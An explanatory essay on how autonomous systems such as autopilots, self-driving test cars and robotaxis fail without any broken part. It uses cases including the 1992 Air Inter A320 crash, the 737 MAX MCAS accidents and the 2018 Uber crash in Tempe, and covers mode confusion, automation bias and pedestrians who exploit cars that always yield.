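# How unexpected human actions and other automated systems cause autonomous systems to fail

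## How can an autonomous system fail when nothing in it is broken?

An autonomous system, such as an aircraft autopilot, a driverless car or a stock-trading program, chooses and carries out actions for some time without a person approving each one. Some failures come from a cracked part or a programming mistake. Others happen even though every part works as specified, because a person did something the designers had not expected or another automated system acted on the same surroundings. These failures are hard to investigate because an engineer who tests each part afterwards may find nothing wrong.

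Suppose a hospital uses a wheeled robot to carry medicines from its pharmacy to the wards. If someone pushes the robot, it stops and waits until a member of staff presses a resume button. Its designers chose this rule so that it wouldn't drive off while someone was holding it. One evening a nurse who hasn't been told about the button pushes the robot into an alcove to make room for a patient's bed in the corridor. In the pharmacy, a technician's screen shows the robot as "waiting", the same status it shows when the robot is waiting for a lift. Two hours later a porter finds the robot with an antibiotic still in its drawer, and the patient who needed it has got worse. The push sensor worked, the software applied the right rule, and the nurse kept the corridor clear, as the hospital requires.

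### The basic terms

The technician in this story is an operator, a person whose job is to direct, supervise or maintain the system. The nurse is a bystander because she affects the system without being responsible for it, as a pedestrian affects a driverless car. The robot standing in an alcove with a dose in its drawer is a hazard, a system state that can lead to harm under some surrounding conditions. Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, define hazards in terms of worst-case conditions, so the hazard exists even on evenings when no patient is in a hurry.

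The stopped robot led to harm partly because the ward kept no antibiotic of its own and the infection left no time for anyone to notice the delay and send another dose. If the ward had kept a spare dose, the stop would have been only a nuisance. Engineers call two parts of a system tightly coupled when a disturbance in one reaches the other before anyone can intervene. The sociologist Charles Perrow, quoted in the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), described tight coupling as having "no slack or buffer or give between two items". Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, though other researchers dispute this.

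Definitions of "autonomous" differ. UNIDIR reserves the word for systems that select actions after assessing their surroundings, and calls those that follow fixed rules "purely automated". Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, applies it to anything that performs a task on its own once a person has switched it on, including toasters and thermostats. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, reports that there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The distinction matters less for failures in which nothing is broken, because even quite simple rules can produce them.

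### Malfunction and failure

A malfunction occurs when a part does not do what its specification requires. Failure is broader. A 2012 US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, whose wording UNIDIR adopts, defined it as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or the system's inability to perform "as intended or designed". The directive listed malfunctions and software coding errors among the possible causes, along with human error, problems in human-machine interaction, degraded communications, enemy action and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) replaced the older directive and repeats its list of causes, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted. The wording may change, since a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's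 *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*.

Whether the hospital robot failed depends on how we read the "or" in "intended or designed", because the robot performed as its makers designed it but not as anyone intended. Scharre leaves out design and defines failure as a loss of effective control, in which the system no longer behaves as its operator intends. On his account, an operator has effective control when she can predict what the system will do in the place where she uses it, including where it will fail, and can correct it when it goes wrong. The technician had neither form of control, because she could not have predicted that a nurse's push would strand the robot, and the word "waiting" gave her no reason to step in.

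UNIDIR also says that a failure, unlike an accident, need not hurt anybody. A system that fails may keep working, but in a very altered way.

In April 2016 UNIDIR held a meeting of experts and turned their discussion into a chart of what might cause an autonomous weapon to fail. The chart includes coding errors, poor design and insufficient testing, but also "user creativity/innovation", poor training, automation bias (people's tendency to rely on a machine's answer and overlook evidence against it) and civilian objects that a weapon might wrongly identify as targets. It also lists "inadvertent interactions", with "flash war" in brackets, a phrase modelled on the flash crashes in which trading algorithms set one another off. Some of these causes need not involve a mistake, since a user who finds a new way to use a system may have done nothing wrong. The chart is based on expert discussion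 rather than a count of accidents and gives no frequencies, so readers cannot use it to rank the causes. Experience in aviation offers some support for it. UNIDIR writes that accidents involving autopilots have happened "even when the system was functioning correctly", because of a poor interface, a distracted operator or a pilot's mistaken picture of what the autopilot was doing.

### The control loop and the ways into it

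That mistaken picture is part of the control loop that an autonomous system runs on. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) describes the usual engineering version of this loop. A sensor measures something about the process being controlled and sends the measurement to the controller as feedback. The controller combines the feedback with any other information it has to form a process model, an internal picture of the state the process is in. A control algorithm then chooses a command based on that model. The command goes to an actuator, such as a motor or a valve, which changes the process, and the sensor measures the result.

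Thomas explains the process model as "beliefs", though in a machine it may be just a stored value that means "on the ground" or "in the air". The algorithm has no other information about the world, so when the value is wrong, even a faultless algorithm issues the command that would be right if the value were correct.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to analysing hazards in such loops, gives an example from aircraft braking. After touchdown, pilots slow the aircraft with thrust reversers, which would be dangerous in flight. Software therefore blocks the reversers until it detects a landing from signs such as weight on the wheels and wheel speed. One aircraft hydroplaned when it landed on a very wet runway, so the software did not detect the landing and kept the reversers locked. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill.

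People also run control loops, and these can conflict with the machine's. In a second case from the handbook, a Tupolev landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012, and the switches that register weight on the wheels did not activate, so the software kept the thrust reversers shut. The pilots expected the reversers to open as usual. Short of runway, they quickly applied high engine power to brake harder, but with the reversers shut, that power drove the aircraft forward until it hit a highway embankment. The pilots' and the software's commands were each consistent with their own model of the aircraft's state, but the two models contradicted each other.

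A person can affect an autonomous system through a command, its surroundings, or maintenance. Even a proper command can cause a failure. Leveson and Thomas describe a Navy pilot who, as part of a planned test, aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile. An antenna stood in the dummy's path, so the software substituted a live missile in a better position, as its designers had intended. Apparently nobody involved in the test knew about that function. The nurse changed the robot's surroundings, since she gave it no instruction and only moved it. Scharre gives an example involving maintenance from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Parts did break in that accident, but a separate problem was that a repair tag for an unrelated system covered the light that would have shown operators a closed valve.

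Another machine can interfere with an autonomous system through an actuator, signal, resource or stored data that both use. In the hospital, the fire-alarm controller might send a lift to the ground floor just as the robot calls it up. The robot's receiver might pick up a sonar pulse from an automatic floor cleaner and register it as a wall. The two machines might need the same charging point at the same time. Or the cleaner might mark a wet corridor as closed on their shared map and not remove the mark after the floor has dried.

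Traditional hazard analysis is poor at finding these routes. It divides a system into components, estimates how likely each is to fail, and combines the estimates. Leveson and Thomas point out that this calculation is valid only if the components operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, and have no feedback between them. In Moscow, the pilots and the braking software met none of those conditions, and an accurate failure rate for each switch and valve would not have revealed the problem.

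### Is the operator inside the system?

An analyst studying interactions has to decide whose interactions count. In 2009 Alexander, Herbert and Kelly, in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, asked whether the operator belongs inside the system or in its environment. The answer changes what the analyst looks at. If the operator is in the environment, the analyst can write "operator intervenes" next to a hazard and move on. If the operator is inside the system, the analyst must also argue that the operator will intervene reliably. Alexander and colleagues complain that discussions of autonomous systems often skip this argument.

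The word "operator" can obscure how many people are involved with an autonomous system. Besides standing by to intervene, humans do the tasks the machine cannot, supply general judgement, interpret between the machine and other people, maintain it, work alongside it and rescue it when it gets stuck. Some of these jobs seldom appear in a safety analysis. Maintenance errors have brought down unmanned aircraft, and a British Army officer was killed in Afghanistan while trying to retrieve one that had come down.

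A machine that works alongside others has to meet requirements that studying the machine alone won't reveal. A car on an empty road can safely keep to either side or drive down the middle, but British drivers keep left so that other drivers can predict where they will be. Alexander and colleagues write that an autonomous system can be "too clever and flexible to be safe", because others need to predict its behavior too.

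For practical purposes, Alexander and colleagues suggest treating the machine, its control interface and one responsible operator as a single unit, the "Combined Autonomous System", and analysing it in the scenarios its designers expect. They call this adequate. It fits the usual legal and political preference for having one person in charge, and it lets the analyst set the same top-level requirements as for a crewed system. But they warn that it leads to "one operator, one site of blame". In the hospital example, the unit would include the technician but not the nurse. They prefer a model of the whole system, in which both people and machines have responsibilities, capabilities and constraints, but in 2009 they could not point to a textbook that would teach a beginner to build one. The handbook by Leveson and Thomas has since partly filled that gap. Even a model of the whole system has a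 boundary, and Alexander and colleagues concede that practical limits will always leave some things outside it.

### What "unanticipated" can mean

An event may be unanticipated because nobody imagined it, because somebody imagined it but dismissed it, or because the designers planned for it at too small a scale. Leveson and Thomas's handbook has a story that roughly fits each case. The handbook deliberately omits references, so the stories serve better as illustrations than as investigated findings.

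To stop thieves, a rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with a device that disabled them if they moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries and turned off the engines, the ferries' movement triggered the device, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. The rental company knew what its device did, and ferry workers knew that ferries move, but apparently nobody had considered the two facts together.

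The Mars Polar Lander had sensors on its legs that signalled when the software should shut down the descent engines. Its engineers expected these sensors to give false signals as the legs unfolded, but the software requirements didn't mention this. The handbook suggests this may have been because the software wasn't supposed to be running at that point. The software engineers then decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor, and it registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. If so, the omission was reasonable until they decided to start the software early.

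The manufacturer had estimated that one lithium-ion battery cell on the Boeing 787 would vent in every 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Parts did break in this case, but the designers had planned for a broken battery and included valves and fans to carry smoke away from the cabin. Their plan did not allow for the battery malfunction also shutting down the unit that powered the valves, which left the valves unable to move.

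These failures need different remedies. A designer facing the ferry problem needs to find out what people outside the project know. If the lander's team had written down why they were ignoring the noise, someone might have reopened the question when the start time changed. Designers also need to check failure rates against experience in service and look for anything a backup shares with the part it backs up.

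Deliberate attacks are a different problem from accidents, but they can exploit the same weaknesses. UNIDIR's chart includes hacking, jamming and spoofing (feeding a system false signals) alongside accidental causes, and INCOSE's slides count intentional and inadvertent losses together. Someone who fed false wheel-speed readings to an aircraft's landing software could mislead it in the same way a wet runway did. Unlike the weather, though, an attacker looks for the weakest sensor and tries another once engineers have protected it.

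## Why do operators act in ways designers did not expect?

When a pilot or driver does something the designers had not planned for, the action usually makes sense given what that person knew at the time. The operator may have misunderstood what the machine was doing, or the designers may have expected a faster or better response than people give. Operators' habits also change, and after months of supervising a reliable machine, they watch it less closely than they did on the first day.

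### A wrong picture of the machine

On many devices, the same input means different things in different modes. On some microwave ovens, entering 200 means two minutes of cooking in one mode and 200 grams of food to defrost in another. Mode confusion is an operator's mistaken belief about which mode a system is in. An operator who acts on that belief makes a mode error. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a textbook chapter, treats mode error as a joint breakdown of person and machine, because it requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a device on which the same input has more than one meaning.

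An automation surprise occurs when automation behaves differently than its operator expected. Pilots describing such events tend to ask "What is it doing now?" or "How did I get into this mode?" Mode confusion often leads to a surprise, but a pilot can also know the mode and be surprised by what it does. It is more dangerous when an operator is wrong about the mode and notices nothing surprising until it is too late.

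Designers add modes because they are useful. A pilot with several ways of descending can pick the one that suits the weather and traffic. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Sarter and Woods argued that this flexibility also demands more of the pilot, who has to know more about the system, choose the right mode for each situation, and keep track of which mode is active and what it is doing. An autopilot may also change mode by itself, for instance when it reaches a selected altitude, so a pilot can lose track without touching anything. Drawing on studies of airline pilots, Sarter and Woods concluded that highly autonomous systems had created new kinds of mode problem, which older work on human-computer interaction did not cover.

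An accident in France shows that something small can lead operators to act in ways designers did not expect. On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 was flying from Lyon to Strasbourg with 96 people on board. The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) recounts that the crew planned one approach but changed to another when the controller warned of a delay. The captain calculated that the new approach needed a descent angle of 3.3 degrees and said so in his briefing.

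The A320's autopilot had two descent modes. The pilot selected a slope in degrees in flight path angle mode, or a rate in feet per minute in vertical speed mode. Both modes used the same knob and the same small display window, which showed the rate in hundreds. The US Federal Aviation Administration's summary *Airbus A320-111* shows that a slope of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute and hit a mountain in the dark less than a minute later. Eighty-seven people died and nine survived.

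We can compare these two commands using the aircraft's ground speed, because the tangent of the descent angle equals vertical speed divided by ground speed. The A320 was moving at about 170 knots, or roughly 17,200 feet per minute, so a 3.3-degree slope would have meant losing about 990 feet per minute. A descent of 3,300 feet per minute gives 3,300 / 17,200 = 0.192, which is the tangent of about 10.9 degrees. The aircraft was descending more than three times as steeply as the captain had announced.

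The gap between a 3.3-degree descent and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute widens as an aircraft slows down for landing. The Commission of Investigation's *Facts Established by the Investigation* (1993) gives about 800 feet per minute as the right rate for this approach at the nominal speed, which matches a 3.3-degree slope at about 137 knots. At that speed, a descent of 3,300 feet per minute has a slope of 13.4 degrees, about four times the correct slope.

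The investigators had to infer the autopilot's mode from the way the aircraft flew. In their simulations, even the steepest slope a pilot could select, 9.9 degrees, produced a descent rate of only about 3,050 feet per minute. Their model also predicted that the autopilot would stop steepening the descent and begin to level off towards its target at about 2,250 feet per minute in vertical speed mode and about 1,965 in angle mode. The flight recording showed this happening at about 2,250, so the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode.

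How the crew came to select that descent is less certain. The captain may have thought he was in angle mode, because he had forgotten to switch or had pressed the wrong button. An identical button right next to the knob showed altitude in metres. Or he may have known he was in vertical speed mode and dialled in "33" because he had that number in mind. The Commission of Investigation rated both explanations "quite probable" and a fault in the control panel "not very probable", but it could not prove any of them. Dialling a remembered number is not strictly mode confusion, but either mistake could go unnoticed on the same display.

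It is harder to understand why neither pilot noticed. Part of the answer is that they were busy. In less than half a minute they extended the flaps, changed heading, started the descent, lowered the landing gear and answered the controller. They were also new to the aircraft, with 162 and 61 hours on the type. And the cockpit gave them several hints but no clear alarm:

- The letters showing the mode were about a third of the size of the digits beside them.
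- The pilots' main display showed the heading, altitude and speed they had selected, but not the descent they had selected.
- The needle showing vertical speed stopped at 2,000 feet per minute. Beyond that, the pilots had to read a two-digit number, which the display should have shown in amber.
- The flight director, a pair of crossed bars that guide the pilot, was centred, because the aircraft was following its command exactly. Pilots read centred bars as a sign that all is well.

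The captain extended the airbrakes twenty-eight seconds before impact. He had evidently seen that the aircraft was getting too fast, but he apparently did not ask why. *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, a synopsis of the case, notes that the aircraft struck the mountain at 2,620 feet, where it should have been at about 4,300. If the captain believed he was in angle mode, he had serious mode confusion and may never have had an automation surprise.

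Before regulators approved the A320, crews flew 50 test flights through deliberately demanding scenarios. Observers recorded 81 crew errors and considered only one a threat to safety. Their analysis did not reveal any problem with the flight modes. However, the Commission later could not establish for certain from the documents which modes the test crews had been using, so the flights may not have tested this part of the panel thoroughly.

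Incidents reported in airline service suggested that errors of this sort went unnoticed for some time about once in every 100,000 flying hours. A320s had flown 1.4 million hours by the end of 1992, which implies about 14 such events, although this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Most pilots would never experience one, and a test programme of 50 flights would almost certainly miss it. After the accident, an update to the display added two zeros, so a descent of 3,300 feet per minute now appears as "-3300" instead of "-33". Engineers can also use model checking to look for such traps, in which a computer explores the states that a design can reach.

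### A wrong picture of the operator

Designers often count on the operator to rescue the system when something goes wrong. To plan for this, they need to know how fast she will recognise the trouble and what she will do about it, but they may be tempted to assume the answers.

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the aircraft's nose down when the wings met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. It did this by moving the stabilizer, the adjustable horizontal surface on the tail. MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and a high angle reading from either of two sensors was enough to trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

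In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Ejere. The accidents killed 346 people. On both flights, one sensor gave a false high reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Although both accidents involved a faulty part, they are relevant here because of how Boeing had expected pilots to respond to a false activation. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines those expectations.

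Boeing had made four main assumptions about pilots. It assumed they would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure. It also assumed that doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength, that pilots would immediately relieve any extra force on the control column, for instance by adjusting the stabilizer, and that they would follow memorised emergency procedures. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models, and FAA rules and guidance allowed them. On this basis, it classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The class determines how strict the safety requirements are.

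Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but the test only moved the stabilizer, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column get heavier and noticed the nose dropping. On the real flights, a false sensor reading moved the stabilizer and also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, as well as alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. The airline pilots had to deal with several problems at once, rather than one, and work out which checklist came first.

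Three crews faced the problem in service, and each responded differently. The first was flying the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. After several nose-down movements, the captain disconnected the stabilizer's electric motor with two cutout switches. He switched the motor back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off again. The crew adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

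On the next flight, a different Lion Air crew countered more than 20 nose-down stabilizer commands from MCAS in six minutes. Boeing had counted on pilots to make this quick adjustment, but the crew did not immediately go on to the cutout procedure, and they did not fully counter the last few commands.

The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But by then the stabilizer was already pushing the nose down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the recorder registered two brief electric adjustments, which suggests that someone had switched the motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

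The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a gap between the assumptions used to certify the 737 MAX and "the real-world experiences of these crews" (quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation). A joint study by the FAA and industry had found in 2002 that there was no method for estimating how likely people were to make mistakes with a particular design. The NTSB thought that better methods probably existed by 2019, but regulators did not require manufacturers to use them. In 2023 an industry working group was still considering whether and how to include the lessons of the 737 MAX in official guidance (GAMA, 2023).

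Pilots can face a similar overload when automation suddenly hands control back to them. In 2009, the probes that measure airspeed on Air France flight 447 became blocked over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly the Airbus A330 by hand while trying to work out what was wrong. The aircraft crashed into the ocean. According to the NTSB's summary, French investigators concluded that the stream of failure messages did not help the crew diagnose the blocked probes quickly or find the right procedure.

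### Operators who adapt

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers who automate a task because people are unreliable still leave people the parts they could not automate. Operators usually have to watch for the machine's failures and take over when one happens. But people are bad at watching for rare events, and they get worse at controlling a process by hand when they seldom do it. As the machine becomes more reliable, its operator gets less practice, and the situations in which she has to act become harder.

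In a 1997 paper, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished ordinary use of automation from misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse means relying on automation too much, and disuse means neglecting or switching off automation that would help. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a task without considering how this affects the people who work with the machine.

Some reliance on automation is unavoidable, so misuse is not necessarily laziness. The Air Inter Commission of Investigation pointed out that pilots must trust an aircraft's systems between checks, since they cannot check everything all the time. Pilots who trust a system a lot rarely check it and may miss a problem, while those who trust it very little can overload themselves with checking. The captain of the Air Inter flight was wary of the A320 in general and had put off moving to it for as long as he could. Yet he seems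 to have trusted its basic autopilot modes almost completely, perhaps because he knew similar ones from older aircraft.

Laboratory experiments have found the same tendency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers do simplified flying tasks while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. The volunteers missed more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. They caught the failures much better when watching the gauges was their only task, which suggests that people with several jobs drop the one that the machine seems to be doing. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who did a simulated flying task with and without an automated aid. Those with the aid missed events that it did not signal and sometimes followed its wrong advice even though reliable instruments contradicted it, a pattern known as automation bias.

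More vigilance may not prevent all such errors. *Considering human/machine interactions*, a guide for developers of self-driving cars by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, cites a health care case study in which operators were still prone to them even when they stayed alert, followed the instructions and said they did not trust the technology.

Safety drivers, who sit in self-driving test cars to catch the software's mistakes, have less to do as the car improves. Their attention drifts, and they come to expect that any sign of danger is a false alarm. Bloomfield and colleagues add that engineers fix the dangerous behaviors drivers report, which are the ones easiest to notice, so the remaining mistakes are increasingly the kind that humans are bad at catching. A falling number of interventions could therefore mean that the car is getting safer, or that its remaining faults are harder to see.

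On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) reconstructs the last few seconds from the federal investigation. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it lost the record of her earlier movement and so could not predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, the software identified an emergency. It then waited one second, as Uber's engineers had designed it to do, in case this was a false alarm.

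The car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before impact, when it was travelling at 39 miles per hour and was about 11 feet from Herzberg. The research that Bloomfield and colleagues review suggests that a driver needs eight to ten seconds to take over comfortably from an automated car. Even then, the car did not brake hard, because Uber's designers had assumed that the operator would intervene. Volvo's own emergency braking did not work while Uber's system was driving.

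Uber's designers were relying on the test car's operator to catch whatever the software missed, but she seems to have trusted the software to drive. According to Macrae, she had been looking down instead of at the road for about a third of the 31.5 minutes the car had been moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Records indicate that her phone was streaming a television show. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Uber's test cars had driven this circuit about 50,000 times. Five months before the crash, the company had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it had no system for checking whether the remaining operator was paying attention.

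Ordinary motorists can fall into the same habit. Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road and be ready to take over. Macrae lists three fatal crashes that the NTSB investigated. In 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under the side of a truck. A few days after the Tempe crash, a Model X drifted out of its lane near a junction and hit a barrier. In 2019 a Model 3 crashed in much the same way as the Model S. Bloomfield and colleagues ask whether an average driver can stay vigilant while the car does most of the driving. They also mention truck drivers who used a system that needs constant supervision as though it would alert them when they had to take over. This is also mode confusion, but it grew out of habit, as drivers saw the system work a few times and came to overestimate what it could do.

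Disuse is less visible because the harm comes from something that did not happen. Air Inter took part in trials of an early ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots when they are about to fly into terrain. The system gave many false alarms, French law did not require it, and the airline decided not to fit it. According to the FAA, the United States had averaged 2.8 accidents a year in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground. After 1978, once American airlines had installed the system, most years had none. Air Inter had begun to buy improved equipment by 1992 but had not yet installed any in its A320s.

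The Commission of Investigation calculated that such a system would have sounded a useful alarm about 18 seconds before the Strasbourg crash. Pilots take five or six seconds on average to react, and the autopilot would have needed another seven to stop the descent, so the crew would have had just enough time. But the Commission declined to conclude that the alarm would have saved the aircraft, because some crews have ignored correct warnings and flown into the ground. Crews who have heard many false alarms may explain away a real one.

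Workarounds are another kind of adaptation. Operators find a quicker way to do something, it works, and it becomes normal practice. At busy moments, some A320 pilots would start a descent by giving the knob one quick turn to a rough value, planning to correct it afterwards. This saved a few seconds, but a pilot who was distracted before correcting the value would leave the wrong one in the autopilot. The Commission considered this a possible but not very likely explanation for the Strasbourg crash. It also observed that people under time pressure tend to skip whichever steps seem least necessary. On the A320, a pilot could choose the value and start the descent with a single knob, but checking the mode meant looking at another part of the panel, so the check was the easiest step to skip.

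### Is it fair to call this human error?

After most accidents, investigators can find something the operator should have done differently. The Air Inter pilots could have read the mode on the display, and the operator in Tempe could have watched the road. *Perspectives on Human Error* criticizes the tendency to stop searching for causes at this point and blame an unreliable individual for undermining a system that otherwise worked.

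Still, there is a serious case for blaming the crew at Strasbourg. The FAA reports that the two pilots had never met before that day, communicated poorly and left out several required callouts. With proper discipline, they would have been monitoring the descent and might well have caught the mistake, whatever its cause. Other crews flew with the same panel for hundreds of thousands of hours. A similar argument applies to the 737 MAX, since one crew found the cutout switches and landed. No designer can prevent every lapse, which is why airlines have two pilots who are supposed to check each other.

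In *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993), the Commission of Investigation accepts that the crew's poor cross-checking played a part, but argues that something will sooner or later distract another crew to the same degree, "whatever the level of training may be". In its view, the design of the autopilot control seemed inherently to encourage certain mix-ups, and the displays gave pilots a poor chance of catching them. The Commission also knew of two similar incidents, in which a ground proximity warning alerted the crews that the autopilot was not in the mode they thought. When different crews make the same mistake with the same control, the control is a more likely explanation than the crews' characters.

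A defender of the design could answer that it may have contributed to the accident without causing it. The Commission could not establish whether the layout alone would have been enough to produce the error, and it found no evidence of a major flaw in how the cockpit displayed the descent. It recommended better training as well as better displays. Modern automation may also prevent many more errors than it introduces, and any crashes it prevents do not appear in accident reports.

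I think these two positions conflict less than they seem to, because people often use them to answer different questions. One question is whether a particular pilot fell short of professional standards, and the other is how to prevent the next accident. The second concerns everyone who will fly the same aircraft, and the case for changing the design is usually stronger there. Adding two zeros to a display, for example, helps tired pilots as well as alert ones. Endsley, a human factors specialist who testified to Congress about the 737 MAX, noted that both the NTSB and an international review had cited neglect of human factors as a contributor to those crashes.

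Tempe is the hardest case for this view, because a confusing display did not make the operator look at her phone, and another operator might have kept her eyes on the road. But Uber employed many operators to watch cars that rarely needed them, for shifts of about eight hours. It had good reason to expect that one of them would look away, even though it could not have known who or when.

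## How do passengers and bystanders disrupt autonomous systems?

Unlike most operators, passengers and bystanders get little or no training on an autonomous system, so they learn what it will do by watching it or trying things out. A pedestrian who has seen a driverless car stop for someone who stepped into the road may expect it to stop for her too, and may start crossing where she used to wait. Designers who predict her behavior from studies of how people act around human drivers may therefore be right at first but wrong within a year.

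### The crossing game

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) applies the game to a pedestrian and a car that reach a crossing at the same time. Each benefits from going first, unless they collide.

The payoffs below are invented for illustration and are in seconds. Each cell gives the pedestrian's payoff first, then the car's.

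| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | 0, −5 | −1,000,000, −100,000 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | −5, −5 | −5, 0 |

The pedestrian would cross and save five seconds if she knew that the car would yield, and she would wait if she knew that it wouldn't, because she would lose a million seconds, or about twelve days, in a collision. With a human driver, she can't be sure which will happen. Let *p* be the probability that the driver fails to stop. She loses 1,000,000 × *p* seconds on average by crossing and 5 seconds by waiting, so she should cross only if *p* is below 1 in 200,000. If one driver in 10,000 fails to stop because they are drunk or looking at a phone, she loses 100 seconds on average by crossing, twenty times what she loses by waiting, so she waits even if she has the right of way.

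A car that always yields makes *p* zero, so the right-hand column of the table no longer matters and crossing is always the pedestrian's better choice. The car loses five seconds to each person who crosses, and if someone new steps out every five seconds, it never moves. Roboticists call this the Freezing Robot Problem. Human drivers get through crowded streets partly because pedestrians can't fully rely on them to stop.

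Millard-Ball's argument assumes that the car has enough distance to brake. The pedestrian must also be able to tell a driverless car from an ordinary one, and knowing that one car will stop helps her little if a human is driving in the next lane. My table leaves out manners and the police, both of which deter some people from stepping into the road. Millard-Ball's argument was a thought experiment about the year 2050, and he didn't consider the outcome entirely bad. Cities could fence pedestrians off the road, but they could also give them more of the street.

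Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a related game with a real vehicle and 27 volunteers, who each crossed in front of it 20 times. When the vehicle's path and the pedestrian's seemed likely to conflict, the software chose partly at random between full speed and half speed every half second. Slowing became more likely as the two got closer, but the pedestrian could never be certain of it. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the recorded moments of conflict, and the vehicle in 43%. This uncertainty seems to have been enough for both sides to get a turn, although Soni and Fox did not test an always-yielding vehicle for comparison.

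The setting was also very artificial. The vehicle's top speed was 0.2 metres per second, and the volunteers had to step on every floor tile, which slowed them to match. They behaved as though a collision were only as bad as a delay of about three seconds, whereas Soni and Fox expect the figure for people in real traffic to be in the millions. One possible reason is that a safety passenger sat in the vehicle and could cut its power at any moment. The passenger made three emergency stops, and each time the volunteer admitted to testing the passenger on purpose and said they would have been less aggressive without this safeguard.

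### Three kinds of robotaxi trouble

In January 2026, Doug Fulop and two other people were riding through San Francisco in a Waymo robotaxi when a man crossed in front of the car, turned back and began to scream at them, Griffith reported in the *New York Times*. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. The car would not drive off with a person so close to it. The passengers phoned Waymo, whose staff said they would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that the passengers would be all right with the doors locked. After about six minutes, onlookers began to cheer the man on, which distracted him. He moved away from the car, and it left.

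Waymo's rule is based on the assumption that a person beside the car is someone the car might hurt, so standing still is safe for everyone. That assumption is nearly always right, but in this case the person outside was the threat, which a taxi driver in the same position would have seen. The attacker needed no technical skill to hold the car in place because he only had to stay near it.

Other passengers have viewed the same rule more favorably. In Los Angeles, five men on electric bicycles surrounded a Waymo carrying the speaker Anders Sorman-Nilsson, banged on the windows for about five minutes, and then gave up. He told Griffith that he felt safe behind locked doors with the cameras recording, and that a human driver might have panicked and made things worse. Waymo called the San Francisco attack a "rare occurrence". Fulop stopped using the service for a time.

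The September case was less frightening. A 25-second video of a Tesla Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, spread online just after Tesla began selling rides in the model. In the video, a man hides behind a pole and jumps into the road as the car approaches. The car stops, and he runs alongside it and tries again. A Jeep behind the Cybercab has to change lanes to get past. Carscoops' *PSA* reports that the car stopped every time.

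Software that predicts pedestrians' movements normally assumes that they are trying to get somewhere and will clear the road once the car lets them. This man wanted the car to stop, so its stopping rewarded him and he jumped in front of it again. Lautier, in *Cet homme s'amuse à se jeter devant un Cybercab*, points out that a human driver would have soon ended the joke by sounding the horn, opening the window or perhaps calling the police. In terms of the crossing game, the man gained attention instead of five seconds, and the car had no way to deter him.

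This behavior was hardly unforeseen. Herger (2026) recalls in *Tesla Cybercab Challenged by Idiot* that Kyle Vogt, the founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, already had a series of videos of people jumping in front of driverless cars to test them, which Herger had written about in 2022.

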